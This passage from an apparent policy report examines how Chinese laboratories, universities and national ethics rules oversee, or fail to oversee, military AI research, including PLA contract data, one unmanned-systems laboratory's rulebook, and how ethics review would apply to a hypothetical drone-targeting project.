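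One weakness of the method is that a panel reading a proposal before the money arrives cannot know that the researchers will put their data on a public website two years later. To catch a case like Duke's, the panel would have to review the project again before the release, or require researchers to come back whenever they changed who could use their data. DukeMTMC's grants might have given a panel the chance for a second review, if they do date from 2015 and 2016, after the filming but mostly before the release.

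Stanford has since extended the review to its other internal grant programs. There seems to be no public sign that it has covered a military grant. A university's research office submits professors' applications to federal sponsors, so the university could try to gain leverage over military grants by holding each application until the panel had seen it. Professors would object if the delay made them miss a deadline, and the sponsor could fund a competing team at a university without the rule.

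## Who supervises military AI work in Chinese universities

Several branches of the Chinese state supervise military AI research in universities. The science ministry oversees the state key laboratories, and defense authorities oversee a separate series of defense key laboratories. The industry ministry runs seven universities with close ties to the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also buys AI research from ordinary civilian universities. Public documents make it fairly clear who appoints a laboratory's director and who can close it, but it is much harder to tell who, if anyone, would turn down a project because the technology was dangerous.

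### Two laboratory systems

The science ministry has the most power over a state key laboratory. Under the 2017 national rules, *国家重点实验室建设与运行管理办法*, which predate the recent reorganization, the ministry approves each laboratory, signs a work plan with it, evaluates it and can close it. A second body, which may be another ministry or a local science office, appoints the director and the head of the academic committee. The rules list national security among the research purposes, so a laboratory can do military work without belonging to the defense series.

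The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) and a military department now called the Equipment Development Department set up the main series of defense laboratories, and both probably still supervise them. SASTIND is a government agency responsible for much of China's defense research outside the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Equipment Development Department is under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, count this series as one of four kinds of laboratory that the Chinese government designates for defense research.

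| Laboratory | Supervisor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| State key laboratory | Science ministry, with another ministry or a local office | Civilian series that may also serve national security |
| Defense science and technology key laboratory | SASTIND and probably the Equipment Development Department | The main military series, begun in 1991 |
| Defense core discipline laboratory | A defense authority, probably SASTIND | Specializes in one field of defense technology |
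| "Type B" key laboratory | Education ministry | Certified as mainly defense research, but not supervised by a military-affiliated body |
| State key laboratory under SASTIND | SASTIND | Has no mention of defense in its official title |

SASTIND's *国防科工局行政审批事项公开目录* (2014), a public list of matters that need the agency's approval, gives some idea of what its supervision involves. An institution needs SASTIND's permission to transfer or lease out key weapons research equipment bought with state money, and SASTIND must consult the military's equipment department before deciding. It also approves the centers that keep measurement standards for the defense industry. Powers like these protect the state's capacity to make weapons and would give officials little reason to examine what one AI project could do.

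### Why the counts conflict

Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. Official figures for state key laboratories rose from 501 in 2018 to 515 in 2019 and 522 at the end of 2020. Weinstein and colleagues found no evidence that China had reached its goal of 700, but their 2022 dataset, which listed 469, was incomplete.

Estimates for the defense laboratories differ much more. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, began with a list of 60 circulating online, apparently copied from a Chinese government page that no longer exists. After removing duplicates and laboratories that had lost their status, it had 56. The institute's *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025) raised the total to 98 because researchers had found 42 more laboratories, not because China had suddenly built them. Stoff and colleagues started with more than 200 known or suspected defense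 laboratories of all four kinds and confirmed 45 that had published with American researchers.

Names cause much of the confusion. Stoff and colleagues found English names containing the word "defense" for only two of those 45 laboratories. A US Department of Defense list gives several names for one defense laboratory at Xidian University, including "National Key Laboratory of Antenna and Microwave Technology", which sounds civilian. Stoff and colleagues sometimes have to use their own judgment. They include a metallurgy laboratory at Central South University because its main work supports the PLA, even though no current authoritative source connects it with the term "national defense".

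The label is also a poor guide to who does military research. Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that many laboratories without it do extensive defense work, some of it classified, and that China's criteria for awarding it are unclear. They argue that foreign partners must assume a designated laboratory looks for military uses in everything it studies, even environmental science. That assumption may be a sensible precaution for an American university choosing partners, but it is not evidence that any particular project has a military purpose.

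Most of the detailed research in English comes from American and allied institutes that study these laboratories as a security risk. Stoff's organization exists to protect American and allied research from foreign interference, and his study urges Congress to cut off science funding for people who collaborate with certain Chinese institutions. A list of aliases is more useful to readers who need to know which laboratories to avoid than an account of how a laboratory chooses its projects. Acquisition Talk's *Report on China’s defense S&T key labs* (2022) reviews the Air Force institute's earlier work favorably but regrets that it contains very little about management or decision-making. Documents from Chinese universities are more useful on those subjects, although their authors have their own reasons to leave things out.

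### What the reorganization changed

China began reorganizing the state key laboratories in 2022. Sun Ninghui, who directed one of them, explained the purpose in *新型举国体制下对国家重点实验室重组的战略思考* (2022), an essay for the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The old laboratories each developed an academic discipline, a task with no end date. Evaluators looked mainly at a laboratory's papers and international standing, and closed it only if it did badly. Sun expected each reorganized laboratory to take responsibility for one national problem and solve it within 10 to 15 years. The state might then close the laboratory or give it another problem, even if it had performed well.

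AI was one of the priority fields, along with computer chips, breeding and cutting carbon emissions. Sun compared a reorganized laboratory to an army brigade with its own tanks, artillery and scouts, able to take on a mission by itself. But he was writing mostly about civilian industry, especially the danger that foreign suppliers would cut China off from advanced chips. He thought the new approach was unsuitable for basic research, and described the essay as one working scientist's limited view.

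If laboratories now work as Sun expected, their researchers may find it harder to refuse a project. A professor in a computer vision laboratory could drop a troubling project and study something else in the field. A laboratory created to solve one problem for the state could not switch topics as easily, and its director would have to explain any switch to the officials who set the problem.

The reorganization also seems to be bringing civilian and defense laboratories closer together. The Air Force institute had expected both to join a single system of "national key laboratories", though Stoff and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this remained to be seen. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics already manages both kinds under one set of rules. Its *南京航空航天大学关于国家级重点实验室建设运行的指导意见* (2023), guidance on running national-level laboratories, follows a standard that the science ministry and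 SASTIND wrote with other departments. The guidance applies to laboratories set up by the science ministry, SASTIND or a military body whose name it abbreviates, apparently the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. A different military body, the equipment department, helped found the older defense series, so it is unclear which part of the military now has the most influence.

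Under the Nanjing guidance, a laboratory's director works there full time and has autonomy over research directions, project organization, spending, hiring and staff assessment. A laboratory led by the university has its own accounts and its own quota of graduate students, and must set up a Communist Party organization. The university assigns managers to the laboratory and must approve any special research policies the laboratory writes. It also assesses some staff separately, including those whose research has major potential for national defense. The director proposes their annual ratings and the university's personnel office confirms them, so a researcher who objected to a defense project would be objecting to the person who helps decide their rating.

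Chongqing University's *重庆大学全国重点实验室建设管理暂行办法* (2024), which expressly covers defense laboratories, spreads power a little more widely. A committee led by the university president makes the major decisions about the laboratories. Within each laboratory, the director's office meeting must decide on major projects, important appointments and large sums of money, so the director does not formally decide these alone. A committee of professors handles promotions and recruitment and considers the laboratory's development plans. This committee could raise concerns about the direction of research, but the rules do not give it a veto over individual projects.

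Neither university's document has a clause on ethics review or on harm from the finished technology. Chongqing's safety clause covers preventing laboratory accidents, and another clause requires laboratories to strengthen staff awareness of secrecy. Projects might still face review under China's national ethics rules or unpublished university rules. The Fujian Provincial Department of Science and Technology's *福建省重点实验室管理办法* (2026), a set of provincial rules, cites national measures for managing the reorganized laboratories. Those measures do not seem to be publicly available, and they could contain requirements that the university documents leave out.

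### The Seven Sons and the secrecy qualification

The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are public universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT):

- Beihang University
- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Harbin Engineering University
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology
- Northwestern Polytechnical University

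The universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) work closely with the PLA and host most of the defense core discipline laboratories. The ministry also has its own series of key laboratories, many of them at these universities. MIIT's *2016年工业和信息化部重点实验室名单* (2016) includes one for intelligent unmanned flight at Beihang and another for unmanned underwater vehicles at Northwestern Polytechnical. Under its *工业和信息化部关于印发重点实验室管理暂行办法的通知* (2014), the ministry plans the series, accredits laboratories and arranges their evaluation, while each laboratory has some independence over staff and money.

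Chinese official accounts describe these laboratories in civilian terms. Under the 2014 rules, their task is to solve technical problems for industry, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2019) presented that year's group, whose fields include AI and cybersecurity, as a way to modernize traditional manufacturing. This could well be true of much of their work, but it does not rule out military customers, because software that keeps an unmanned submarine on course can help it inspect a pipeline or lay a mine.

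SASTIND's influence extends well beyond the Seven Sons. Stoff and colleagues found that it jointly administers at least 58 civilian universities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counted at least 68 universities that SASTIND supervises or that China officially describes as part of the defense system. A university can therefore answer to the education ministry for its teaching and to a defense agency for part of its research.

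A university also needs a secrecy qualification before it can take classified weapons contracts. ASPI's *Glossary*, part of its guide to Chinese universities with defense ties, calls this "security credentials". The qualification is a research security measure because it concerns whether an institution can protect secret information, not what the research could do. It may be irrelevant to contracts that the PLA announces publicly.

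### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have tried for decades to bring military and civilian industry closer together. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the effort to Deng Xiaoping, who in 1978 encouraged defense companies to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defense policy. Fusion lets the PLA draw on civilian technology and opens defense contracts to more competitors, including companies and universities with no military history.

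American officials and researchers often treat the policy as a reason to distrust Chinese universities. Its defenders could fairly reply that the United States also relies on civilian universities for military research, through Pentagon grants and affiliated centers. According to McFaul and colleagues, Chinese policymakers studied practices in other countries, including the United States, while developing the policy. Another Chinese argument for tighter state direction of research, given in Sun's essay, is that foreign restrictions left the country little choice but to develop essential technology itself.

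These are reasons for a government to want universities to do military research, but they do not settle who should review it. Fusion can make review harder, because a military project may go to a university with little experience of such work. The policy's name is also becoming a less useful clue, because Beijing now uses it less often in public, although McFaul and colleagues see no change in the policy's goals.

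### What the PLA buys from universities

McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and large language models, which also extracted the winners, other bidders and prices. They checked some of the results by hand. A contract counted as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, a definition broad enough to include logistics systems and virtual reality as well as drones.

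At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, after combining subsidiaries with their parent organizations where they could. Research institutions in this group won 423 contracts, 114 of which went to the Seven Sons. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33, the most of the seven. One of its contracts, worth almost $700,000, was for designing and verifying an algorithm, and another was for a decision-making system that combines people and machines.

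The sums were usually small by military standards. Research institutions received an average of about $161,000 for each contract with a published price, less than a quarter of the average for state-owned companies. A $161,000 contract could pay for a few researchers to write a piece of software. About 36% of the research institutions' contracts had no published price.

The dataset excludes classified contracts, which probably include some of the most sensitive work, and is missing some notices from January through April 2023. McFaul and colleagues therefore warn against using it to describe all the AI that the PLA buys. It is good evidence that the universities it lists took military AI contracts, but weak evidence that other universities did not.

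Many of the winners were civilian universities. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI had rated 29 as high or very high risk for their defense and security ties, and 14 as medium or low. The other eight were not in its guide. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. A foreign researcher who checked only the rating could easily have missed this work.

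Some of the contracts may have made military AI safer. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the work was probably meant to test how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua University won another to generate artificial targets for drones, which could help the PLA find mistakes in a drone's targeting software before using it in combat. As with the Pentagon's testing, this work would not necessarily protect civilians from a weapon that performed as intended.

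### Shanghai Jiao Tong University's contracts

Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts, the most of any university McFaul and colleagues highlight outside the Seven Sons. They classify it as civilian, meaning the education ministry, a local government or another agency outside the security services supervises it. It is well known internationally for AI research and has no direct affiliation with the PLA. But it has signed research agreements with state-owned makers of military aircraft and warships, and in a 2022 speech its president praised its work to promote military-civil fusion.

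McFaul and colleagues name only one of the 15 contracts. The PLA announced it in November 2023 under the title "Research on Bidirectional Control Method for Neural Network Decision-Making Module". A neural network is software that learns patterns from examples, and a decision-making module would use those patterns to choose or recommend an action. The control method might let an operator correct the software or let the software direct other machines. The title does not show which, and it does not mention a weapon, a mission or the part of the PLA that wanted the research. The other 14 contracts could be more or less dangerous.

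The public account of the contracts does not describe any oversight. The data McFaul and colleagues drew from the award notices covers who bid, who won and often the price, but not whether the university reviewed the project before bidding, which officials could stop it or whether students worked on it. An award notice is a purchasing document, so it might omit an ethics review that took place. McFaul and colleagues report that tender documents contain more about the technology the PLA wants. Those documents might show what a university knew when it decided to bid.

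It is also hard to connect a contract to a laboratory and its supervisors. Harbin Engineering University, for example, lists 59 research institutes on its website and won 10 of the contracts. One of those institutes, a key laboratory for AI that McFaul and colleagues point to, does not appear in their data. The science ministry might evaluate a laboratory every few years without looking at a contract that one of its professors won through another part of the university. SASTIND might supervise the university's classified work but not look at a small contract that the PLA announced publicly.

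Shanghai Jiao Tong could still have declined to bid on a project it disliked. The PLA put these contracts out to competition, and nearly 3,800 organizations appear in the notices as bidders. Declining would not have meant turning down the university's main sponsor, as it would for an American affiliated center. But the president's speech suggests that Shanghai Jiao Tong wanted this kind of work, and a professor who advised against bidding would have been arguing against university policy as well as giving up the money.

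## The rulebook of a Chinese state key laboratory for unmanned systems

Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and Tongji University in Shanghai jointly run the state key laboratory of autonomous intelligent unmanned systems. Under its published rules, the director has wide powers, researchers may take on classified military projects, and an ethics committee must approve some research before it starts. The committee's principles protect people who take part in experiments but include no test for what a drone swarm might do once it leaves the laboratory.

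The rules fill an undated 15-part collection, *实验室管理制度汇编*. There seems to be no later public version.

### What the laboratory studies

The laboratory's Tongji website describes four lines of research: machine perception of large, changing scenes; robots modeled on animals; groups of machines that make decisions together; and systems that keep learning through interaction. Much of the site's news is about civilian work, including AI tools for gene editing. Tongji's wider research on unmanned systems is also mostly civilian. Tongji's *2022 年度学科交叉联合攻关项目通过结题验收项目清单*, a university-wide list of completed projects, includes a tile-laying robot, a way to manage diabetics' blood sugar, and a method for contests between opposing unmanned swarms.

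The military ties are clearer in Beijing. Beijing Institute of Technology's *School of Automation* (2023) lists the school's strengths, including guidance for flight vehicles, navigation for unmanned ground vehicles and coordination among many machines. In its 2019 application to open a degree in unmanned systems, the institute placed the subject in the weapons category.

The school's dean, Sun Jian, lists two "defense projects" on a faculty page. One was basic research on commanding and controlling unmanned swarms, from 2020 to 2023. The other was on joint planning by people and machines. Sun and Xin's *Special Issue on New Frontiers of Autonomous Intelligent Unmanned Systems* gives the unmanned-systems laboratory as their affiliation, so Sun appears to belong to it. But the faculty page does not connect either project with the laboratory, so the projects are evidence about Sun's work more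 than about the laboratory's contracts.

A third project on Sun's page deals with networked fire control, which aims and fires weapons using information shared among them. A national science fund for outstanding young researchers paid for the project, rather than a defense body, so someone who judged it by its funder would have taken it for civilian work.

*Control System of Ground-based Moving Platforms* (Sun, Deng and Chen, 2018) explains the purpose of this kind of research in a review of tanks, artillery, air defenses and the systems that command them. Command and control determines which target to attack, and fire control determines how. Sun, Deng and Chen expect the two to merge. Between them is a mathematical problem called weapon-target assignment, in which software works out which weapon should attack which target. An attacker usually tries to do the most damage, and a defender to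 protect important sites. The number of possible pairings grows so quickly that existing methods work well only for small battles, and most of them ignore uncertainty.

The review also covers software that recognizes targets. It describes a study in which researchers trained a neural network on pictures of aircraft carriers, other warships and planes, including American F-35s and B-52s. Sun and colleagues list many unsolved problems, all technical, such as recognizing targets on a cluttered battlefield, but they do not discuss civilians near the target.

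The third author, Chen Jie, directs the unmanned-systems laboratory, according to an online biography. Chen has worked on ground weapons for years. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2013) had already surveyed command, fire control and the control of weapon platforms in *Modeling, Optimization and Control in Ground-based Digital Weapon Systems*. Chen, Sun and Wang (2022) treated the field more broadly in a later commentary, *From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, and wrote that defense strategists, investors and policymakers were paying more attention to AI.

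### An older laboratory at the same institute

Sun, Deng and Chen listed their affiliation in their 2018 review as a different laboratory at the Beijing institute, one for the intelligent control of complex systems. That laboratory issued its own rulebook, *复杂系统智能控制与决策国家重点实验室管理规章制度汇编* (2014), on a trial basis. The laboratory already called itself a state key laboratory, but at the time it was a "cultivation" laboratory that the science and industry ministries were jointly developing.

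The unmanned-systems laboratory probably grew out of this older one. Beijing Institute of Technology hosts the new rulebook on the older laboratory's website, and Sun and Chen have belonged to both laboratories. The new laboratory was admitting doctoral students by autumn 2023, soon after China began reorganizing its state key laboratories. Chen became president of Tongji in 2018, which may help explain why Tongji is a partner. However, there seems to be no public statement that one laboratory replaced the other, and Beijing Institute of Technology still listed the older one on its English research page in mid-2026. The institute could have kept both laboratories, or reused the older one's website for the new one.

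The two rulebooks describe the laboratories' purposes differently. The 2014 rules required the complex-systems laboratory to choose research directions that met the needs of national defense and the economy. The new rules refer to frontier science and "major national needs" and mention military projects only in the chapter on secrecy. Given what Sun and Chen work on, the new wording is weak evidence that the research has changed.

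### How a project gets approved

The director is responsible for hiring lead researchers, organizing research, spending money and assessing staff. Important decisions go to a directors' meeting, which seems to consist mainly of the director and deputies. The meeting chooses research directions, decides which projects to start, hires and rates staff, admits master's and doctoral students, and approves any expense above 30,000 yuan (about $4,000).

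Suppose a deputy director wants the laboratory to develop drones that search a coastline together. Under the laboratory's rulebook, the deputy must first reach a preliminary agreement with the director. The other members receive an outline two days before the meeting. At the meeting, the deputy presents the plan, the others comment, and the director sums up and announces a decision. The decision needs majority support, and a proposal without it goes back for more study. Members could therefore hold up a project that the director wanted. A deputy would find it harder to stop an existing project, because the director would have to agree before the question reached the agenda.

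Once the meeting has decided, its members must carry out the decision unconditionally. They may keep a different opinion but may not express it afterwards, and they may not tell others about the decision without authorization. Company boards and government cabinets often have a similar rule, and here too it gives staff one clear instruction. But a deputy who thought a project was dangerous and lost the vote could not warn the researchers assigned to it. The meeting may reconsider a decision if circumstances change or new problems appear, so a failed test could reopen the question.

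An academic committee of Chinese and foreign experts advises on the laboratory's direction and reviews its projects. It usually meets once a year, with at least two thirds of its members present, and its chair can call some of them together at other times. The committee has no stated power to block a project, and a project could easily run for months between meetings before the committee hears of it.

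Under its rules, the committee at the complex-systems laboratory was more independent. It could have at most 15 members, no more than a third of them from the Beijing institute. It chose which outside researchers received money from the laboratory's open fund and rated their progress, and a poor rating ended the funding. The new rules don't limit the number of insiders, and the laboratory itself organizes the expert review of outside applications. Even the old committee had this power only over grants to outsiders, not the laboratory's main projects.

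Outsiders who apply for funding must now describe their goals, expected results and budget. Those who receive it report every quarter on progress, spending, staffing and international cooperation. Neither list includes possible harm, although the application form may ask about it.

The rules may also be a poor guide to who runs the laboratory. According to Chen's biography, Chen became a vice minister of education in December 2022 and Communist Party secretary of Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, in November 2024. A university's party secretary probably has little time for meetings about a single drone project. The executive deputy director takes charge when the director is away, so the deputy may make many of the decisions.

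### How the laboratory protects secrets

Researchers who take on a major classified military project must register it beforehand with their university's research and secrecy offices and accept supervision. The Chinese term for this step, 备案, ordinarily means putting something on file, not asking for permission. The two offices might still object to a project, but the rule lists no grounds for objecting. The clause does not prove that the laboratory has classified projects under way, because a laboratory could include such a clause as a precaution.

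Sharing classified work with another organization does need the university's approval, and the contract must set out how the partner will keep it secret. The other precautions are strict but fairly ordinary for classified research:

- Computers used for secret projects may not connect to the internet.
- Staff may not discuss secrets by email, on WeChat or in online meetings.
- Foreign guest researchers and official trips abroad need secrecy approval.
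- The laboratory's leaders decide in advance what visitors from outside will see.
- When foreigners visit, staff must keep to an agreed account of the work.

Because the rules require an agreed account, a visit is less useful for checking safety. A foreign partner who asked whether the laboratory had ever turned down a military project would probably hear the approved answer. That answer might be true, but it would be hard to check by asking someone else in the building.

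Researchers must complete unspecified formalities before sending out a paper, and supervisors must check their students' papers for secrets. The 2014 rules were more explicit, requiring anyone who submitted a paper in China or abroad to have the institute review it for secrets first. Supervisors are well placed to recognize sensitive details because they know the project, and they have good reason to hold back a doubtful paper. The new laboratory lists leaking secrets as academic misconduct, along with plagiarism and falsifying data.

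These research security checks could catch a paper that revealed a secret radar frequency, but they don't require a supervisor to ask whether a published method could help someone attack a crowd.

If the laboratory's secrecy chapter conflicts with a higher authority's secrecy rules, the higher authority's rules apply. A classified project could therefore have requirements, including safety requirements, that do not appear in the public collection.

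### What the rules tell graduate students

Graduate students apply to work in the laboratory by submitting a form, signed by their supervisor, that gives the name, purpose and timing of their experiment. Most of the chapter on students deals with equipment and housekeeping. Students must switch off the power and water when they finish, and they may not smoke, play cards or use electric kettles.

The chapter does not require anyone to tell students who funds a project or whether it has a military purpose, and it gives them no procedure for declining a project. The two universities' own rules for graduate students take precedence and might cover these points. Within the laboratory, a student with doubts about a project would probably have to raise them first with the supervisor, who signs the student's application, checks the student's papers and may lead the project.

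Students who leave must hand over their notebooks, data and experimental materials. They may keep data they need for an analysis or a paper if the laboratory records it in writing, but must return or destroy it by a deadline. They may not release unpublished results. Many laboratories have rules like these to protect their discoveries. Here, the rules would also mean that a former student who wanted to warn others about a dangerous system had very little evidence.

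### What the ethics committee can do

The 2014 rulebook has no ethics chapter. *伺服运动系统驱动与控制重点实验室管理规章制度汇编* (2019), the rules of another laboratory attached to the institute's automation school, doesn't have one either, judging by its table of contents. The unmanned-systems laboratory's ethics chapter cites two national policy documents in its opening article, so national policy probably prompted the chapter.

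On paper, anyone who works at the laboratory or in its name must get the committee's approval before starting research that raises ethical issues. The committee also supervises the work afterwards. It can use a faster procedure for low-risk studies that involve no vulnerable people, but for everything else the members meet and vote.

| Step | Who takes part | Vote | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
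| Reviewing a study at a meeting | More than half the members | More than two thirds of those present | None stated |
| Checking a complaint | At least two people | None | Committee assigns them within 10 working days |
| Opening a formal case | More than half the members, and at least five | More than two thirds of those present | Meeting within 14 working days |
| Investigating | A team the committee sets up | None | 30 days, with extensions possible |
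| Reaching a conclusion | The whole committee | Two thirds of all members | 10 working days |

Anyone inside or outside the laboratory may complain, in writing or in person, and may ask the committee to keep their name confidential. Committee members with a conflict of interest must declare it and step aside or, if they cannot step aside, tell the applicant about it. If the committee upholds a complaint, it recommends a penalty, which can range from criticism to suspending the project, recovering its funding and rejecting the researcher's new applications for a time. The most serious cases can go to the university for disciplinary action.

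The chapter does not specify who appoints the committee, how many members it has or whether any come from outside the laboratory. The committee is supposed to write its own charter, which might settle these questions but does not seem to be public. If the director chose the members from the laboratory's staff, they would review projects that the director had already approved, and some members would depend on the directors' meeting for their annual ratings.

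Parts of the ethics chapter appear to come from elsewhere. Its complaint procedure closely follows the one in the laboratory's chapter on academic misconduct, including the 10-day, 14-day and 30-day limits. The academic committee investigates misconduct cases, and the ethics committee investigates cases under the ethics chapter. However, one sentence in the ethics chapter has the academic committee invite outside experts to investigate if the accused is the head of the laboratory or a member of the ethics committee. The drafters probably copied the procedure and didn't change the committee's name in that sentence. A hidden bookmark in the file also contains the title of the rules for a state key laboratory of software engineering.

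Organizations often copy rules, and copied rules are just as binding as original ones. But the copying makes it less likely that the drafters wrote the chapter with armed drones or swarms in mind.

### Whom the principles protect

The chapter's six principles for research in AI and related fields are all about people who take part in experiments. Participants must agree freely and may withdraw at any time. Their safety and rights come before benefits to science or society, and risks must be reasonable in relation to benefits. Researchers must cover participants' expenses, protect their privacy and make sure they get free treatment if an experiment injures them. Children, pregnant women and people with mental illness or intellectual disabilities need special protection.

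The committee's specific powers have the same focus. It may check the number of participants in a study, the safety and scientific soundness of the methods, and people's welfare. The chapter's examples of violations are leaking private information, discriminating against people and forcing them into experiments.

Suppose one team at the laboratory asks student volunteers to steer ten drones with a headset that reads their brain activity. The committee would ask whether the students had agreed, whether the headset could hurt them and who would see the recordings. Suppose another team uses only computer simulations to improve how a hundred drones divide up targets. This research could lead to harm to far more people than the headset study, but none of the six principles applies to it because it has no human participants.

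The chapter does leave some room for a wider review. The duty to apply covers research that raises ethical issues, even if it involves no participants, and the stated aim is to identify and resolve ethical risks in research. The chapter doesn't forbid the committee from considering what a finished system might do, whereas the federal rule for American human-subjects boards excludes long-range effects. A determined committee in Beijing could therefore ask about the simulated swarm without breaking its own rules.

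Its members would have to set their own criteria, however, including how reliably the swarm must tell a soldier from a farmer, whether a person must approve each attack, and how much danger to bystanders is too much. They might also never learn of the project, because the chapter relies on researchers to apply and does not list the kinds of project that raise ethical issues. An engineer who thinks of weapon-target assignment as a math problem might in good faith see no reason to apply.

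Anyone may complain to the ethics committee, so a complaint could bring a project to its attention that researchers had not submitted, but the laboratory's other rules make this harder. An outsider is unlikely to know about a classified project. A deputy director who had argued against it would know, but people who attend directors' meetings are not allowed to express disagreement afterwards, and it is unclear from the rulebook whether this ban covers confidential complaints. The deputy would also have to argue that the project broke one of the six ethical principles, none of which mentions the people a weapon might hit.

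There seems to be no public record of the committee's members, its meetings or any project it has refused. The committee may have turned down dangerous work in private or never met at all. A refusal on safety grounds could be secret if the project was classified, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the committee approves every project.

The laboratory could add the missing test with a short amendment. A seventh principle could cover people whom a finished system might harm, and applicants could be required to identify those people and describe what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it. Making the committee independent enough to apply the principle would be harder. The committee would have to overrule the director to refuse a swarm project for the military, in a laboratory whose purpose is to meet major national needs.

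## China's ethics review rules applied to a military AI project

China's national ethics rules give a university committee broader grounds for stopping a weapons project than the unmanned-systems laboratory's own ethics chapter does. A committee can refuse an AI project because of what the finished system might do, and the government must organize a second review of some highly autonomous systems. No clause expressly exempts military research. But several clauses could take a classified project out of the ordinary review process, and there seems to be no public record of how anyone has reviewed an AI weapons project under these rules.

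### How the review works

The policy comes from the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), which the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued jointly. It makes universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own research, and calls for a national list of high-risk projects that researchers must register. It also forbids any organization or individual from doing research that harms human life, with no exception for the armed forces. Read literally, this would outlaw most weapons research, but officials presumably don't read it that way, since the Chinese state funds a great deal of such research.

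The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) took effect on 1 December 2023 and turned the policy into a procedure. An organization that works in AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Research on people or animals needs review, as does other research that may create ethical risks to life and health, the environment or public order. A weapons project that runs entirely on computers could therefore need approval, although an American human-subjects board would probably not review it.

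In April 2026 the industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other bodies released trial measures specifically for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an English translation. These AI Measures specify what an application must contain and what a committee should consider, and leave most other matters to the 2023 rules. Together, the two documents create one procedure for ordinary projects and a longer one for projects on the high-risk list.

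| | Ordinary project | Listed high-risk project |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | A committee of at least seven, including outsiders and experts in ethics and law | The same committee, then a government panel of at least five experts |
| Vote | At least five members present, two thirds of whom must agree | The same, then two thirds of the whole panel |
| Usual time limit | 30 days after the committee accepts the application | Up to 30 more days for the panel |
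| Follow-up reviews | At least every 12 months | At least every 6 months |
| National registration | The committee only | The committee and the project |

Under the two-thirds rule, if five members attend, four must vote for approval, so two opponents can hold up a project. Refusal also takes four votes, so a divided committee may reach no decision, and the team cannot start without approval. The committee can also send a project back for changes, or suspend or end it after a follow-up review. Under the AI Measures, a team that objects to a decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

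A university breaks the 2023 rules if it starts a project without approval, goes beyond what its committee approved or interferes with the review. Under the 2022 policy, officials can stop the research, recover the money and bar the people responsible from government-funded projects for a time. The AI Measures have no separate penalties and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research (SESEC, *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, 2026).

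Enforcement could be awkward for military work. The university is the first to investigate violations by its own staff. Under the 2023 Measures, the body that manages a project set up with government funding organizes the investigation. If that clause covers PLA contracts, a military office could end up investigating violations in a weapons project it had ordered.

### A drone project goes to the committee

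Suppose a team at one of the seven universities under MIIT signs a contract with the PLA to write software that lets a group of drones find vehicles, identify the military ones and choose which to attack. Suppose also that the contract is unclassified, like those in the PLA's public award notices, so secrecy does not complicate the review.

The team leader applies to the university's ethics committee. Under the AI Measures, the application must describe the algorithms, the data, the test methods, the source of funding, and the expected uses and users. It must also assess the ethical risks of those uses and include a plan for emergencies. An honest team leader would therefore tell the committee that the PLA was paying for the software and meant to use it to attack targets.

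*项目申请阶段伦理审查受理范围与操作步骤* (2026) gives instructions for researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China's institute in Suzhou who need an ethics certificate for a funding bid. The AI form allows 300 Chinese characters, about a paragraph, for the risks and how the team will control them, so an application can leave out much of the detail. The funders it lists are all civilian science programs, and the uses it lists include teaching, public services and engineering. A military drone team would have to choose "other" for its funder and probably for its use. The form does ask whether the project involves a highly autonomous decision system, so a truthful answer would alert the committee. Researchers who win the funding must apply again for a full review.

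The committee then considers six criteria. None of them mentions weapons, but each raises a question about the drones.

| Criterion | What the committee looks for | A question about the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Social value, and risks in proportion to benefits | Whose deaths count as a risk? |
| Fairness | Well-chosen training data and steps against bias | Has the software seen enough civilian trucks to tell them from army trucks? |
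| Controllability | Software that copes with interference, and users who can intervene | Can an operator call off an attack if the enemy jams the radio? |
| Transparency | Reasonable disclosure of purpose, logic and risks | How much can the team disclose about a weapon? |
| Accountability | Records of the data, algorithms and models at every stage | Do the records survive if the drone crashes? |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data | Who appears in the training video? |

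Controllability is probably the hardest criterion for this project to meet. One reason to let drones choose targets is that jamming can cut them off from their operators, who then cannot intervene. The committee could require the drones to hold fire when they lose contact. The PLA might answer that such drones would be useless in the war it is preparing for.

The well-being criterion allows more argument. The team could claim that accurate drones would spare Chinese soldiers and kill fewer bystanders than artillery. The committee would have to weigh those benefits against the chance that the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. But the rules do not settle whether the well-being of foreign civilians or enemy soldiers counts, and they do not mention the laws of war or require a person to approve each attack. A committee could find grounds in the text to refuse the project, but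 could also approve it without breaking any rule.

A committee applying the national rules has to consider how the system is expected to be used, which the six principles in the laboratory's rulebook do not require.

### The second review

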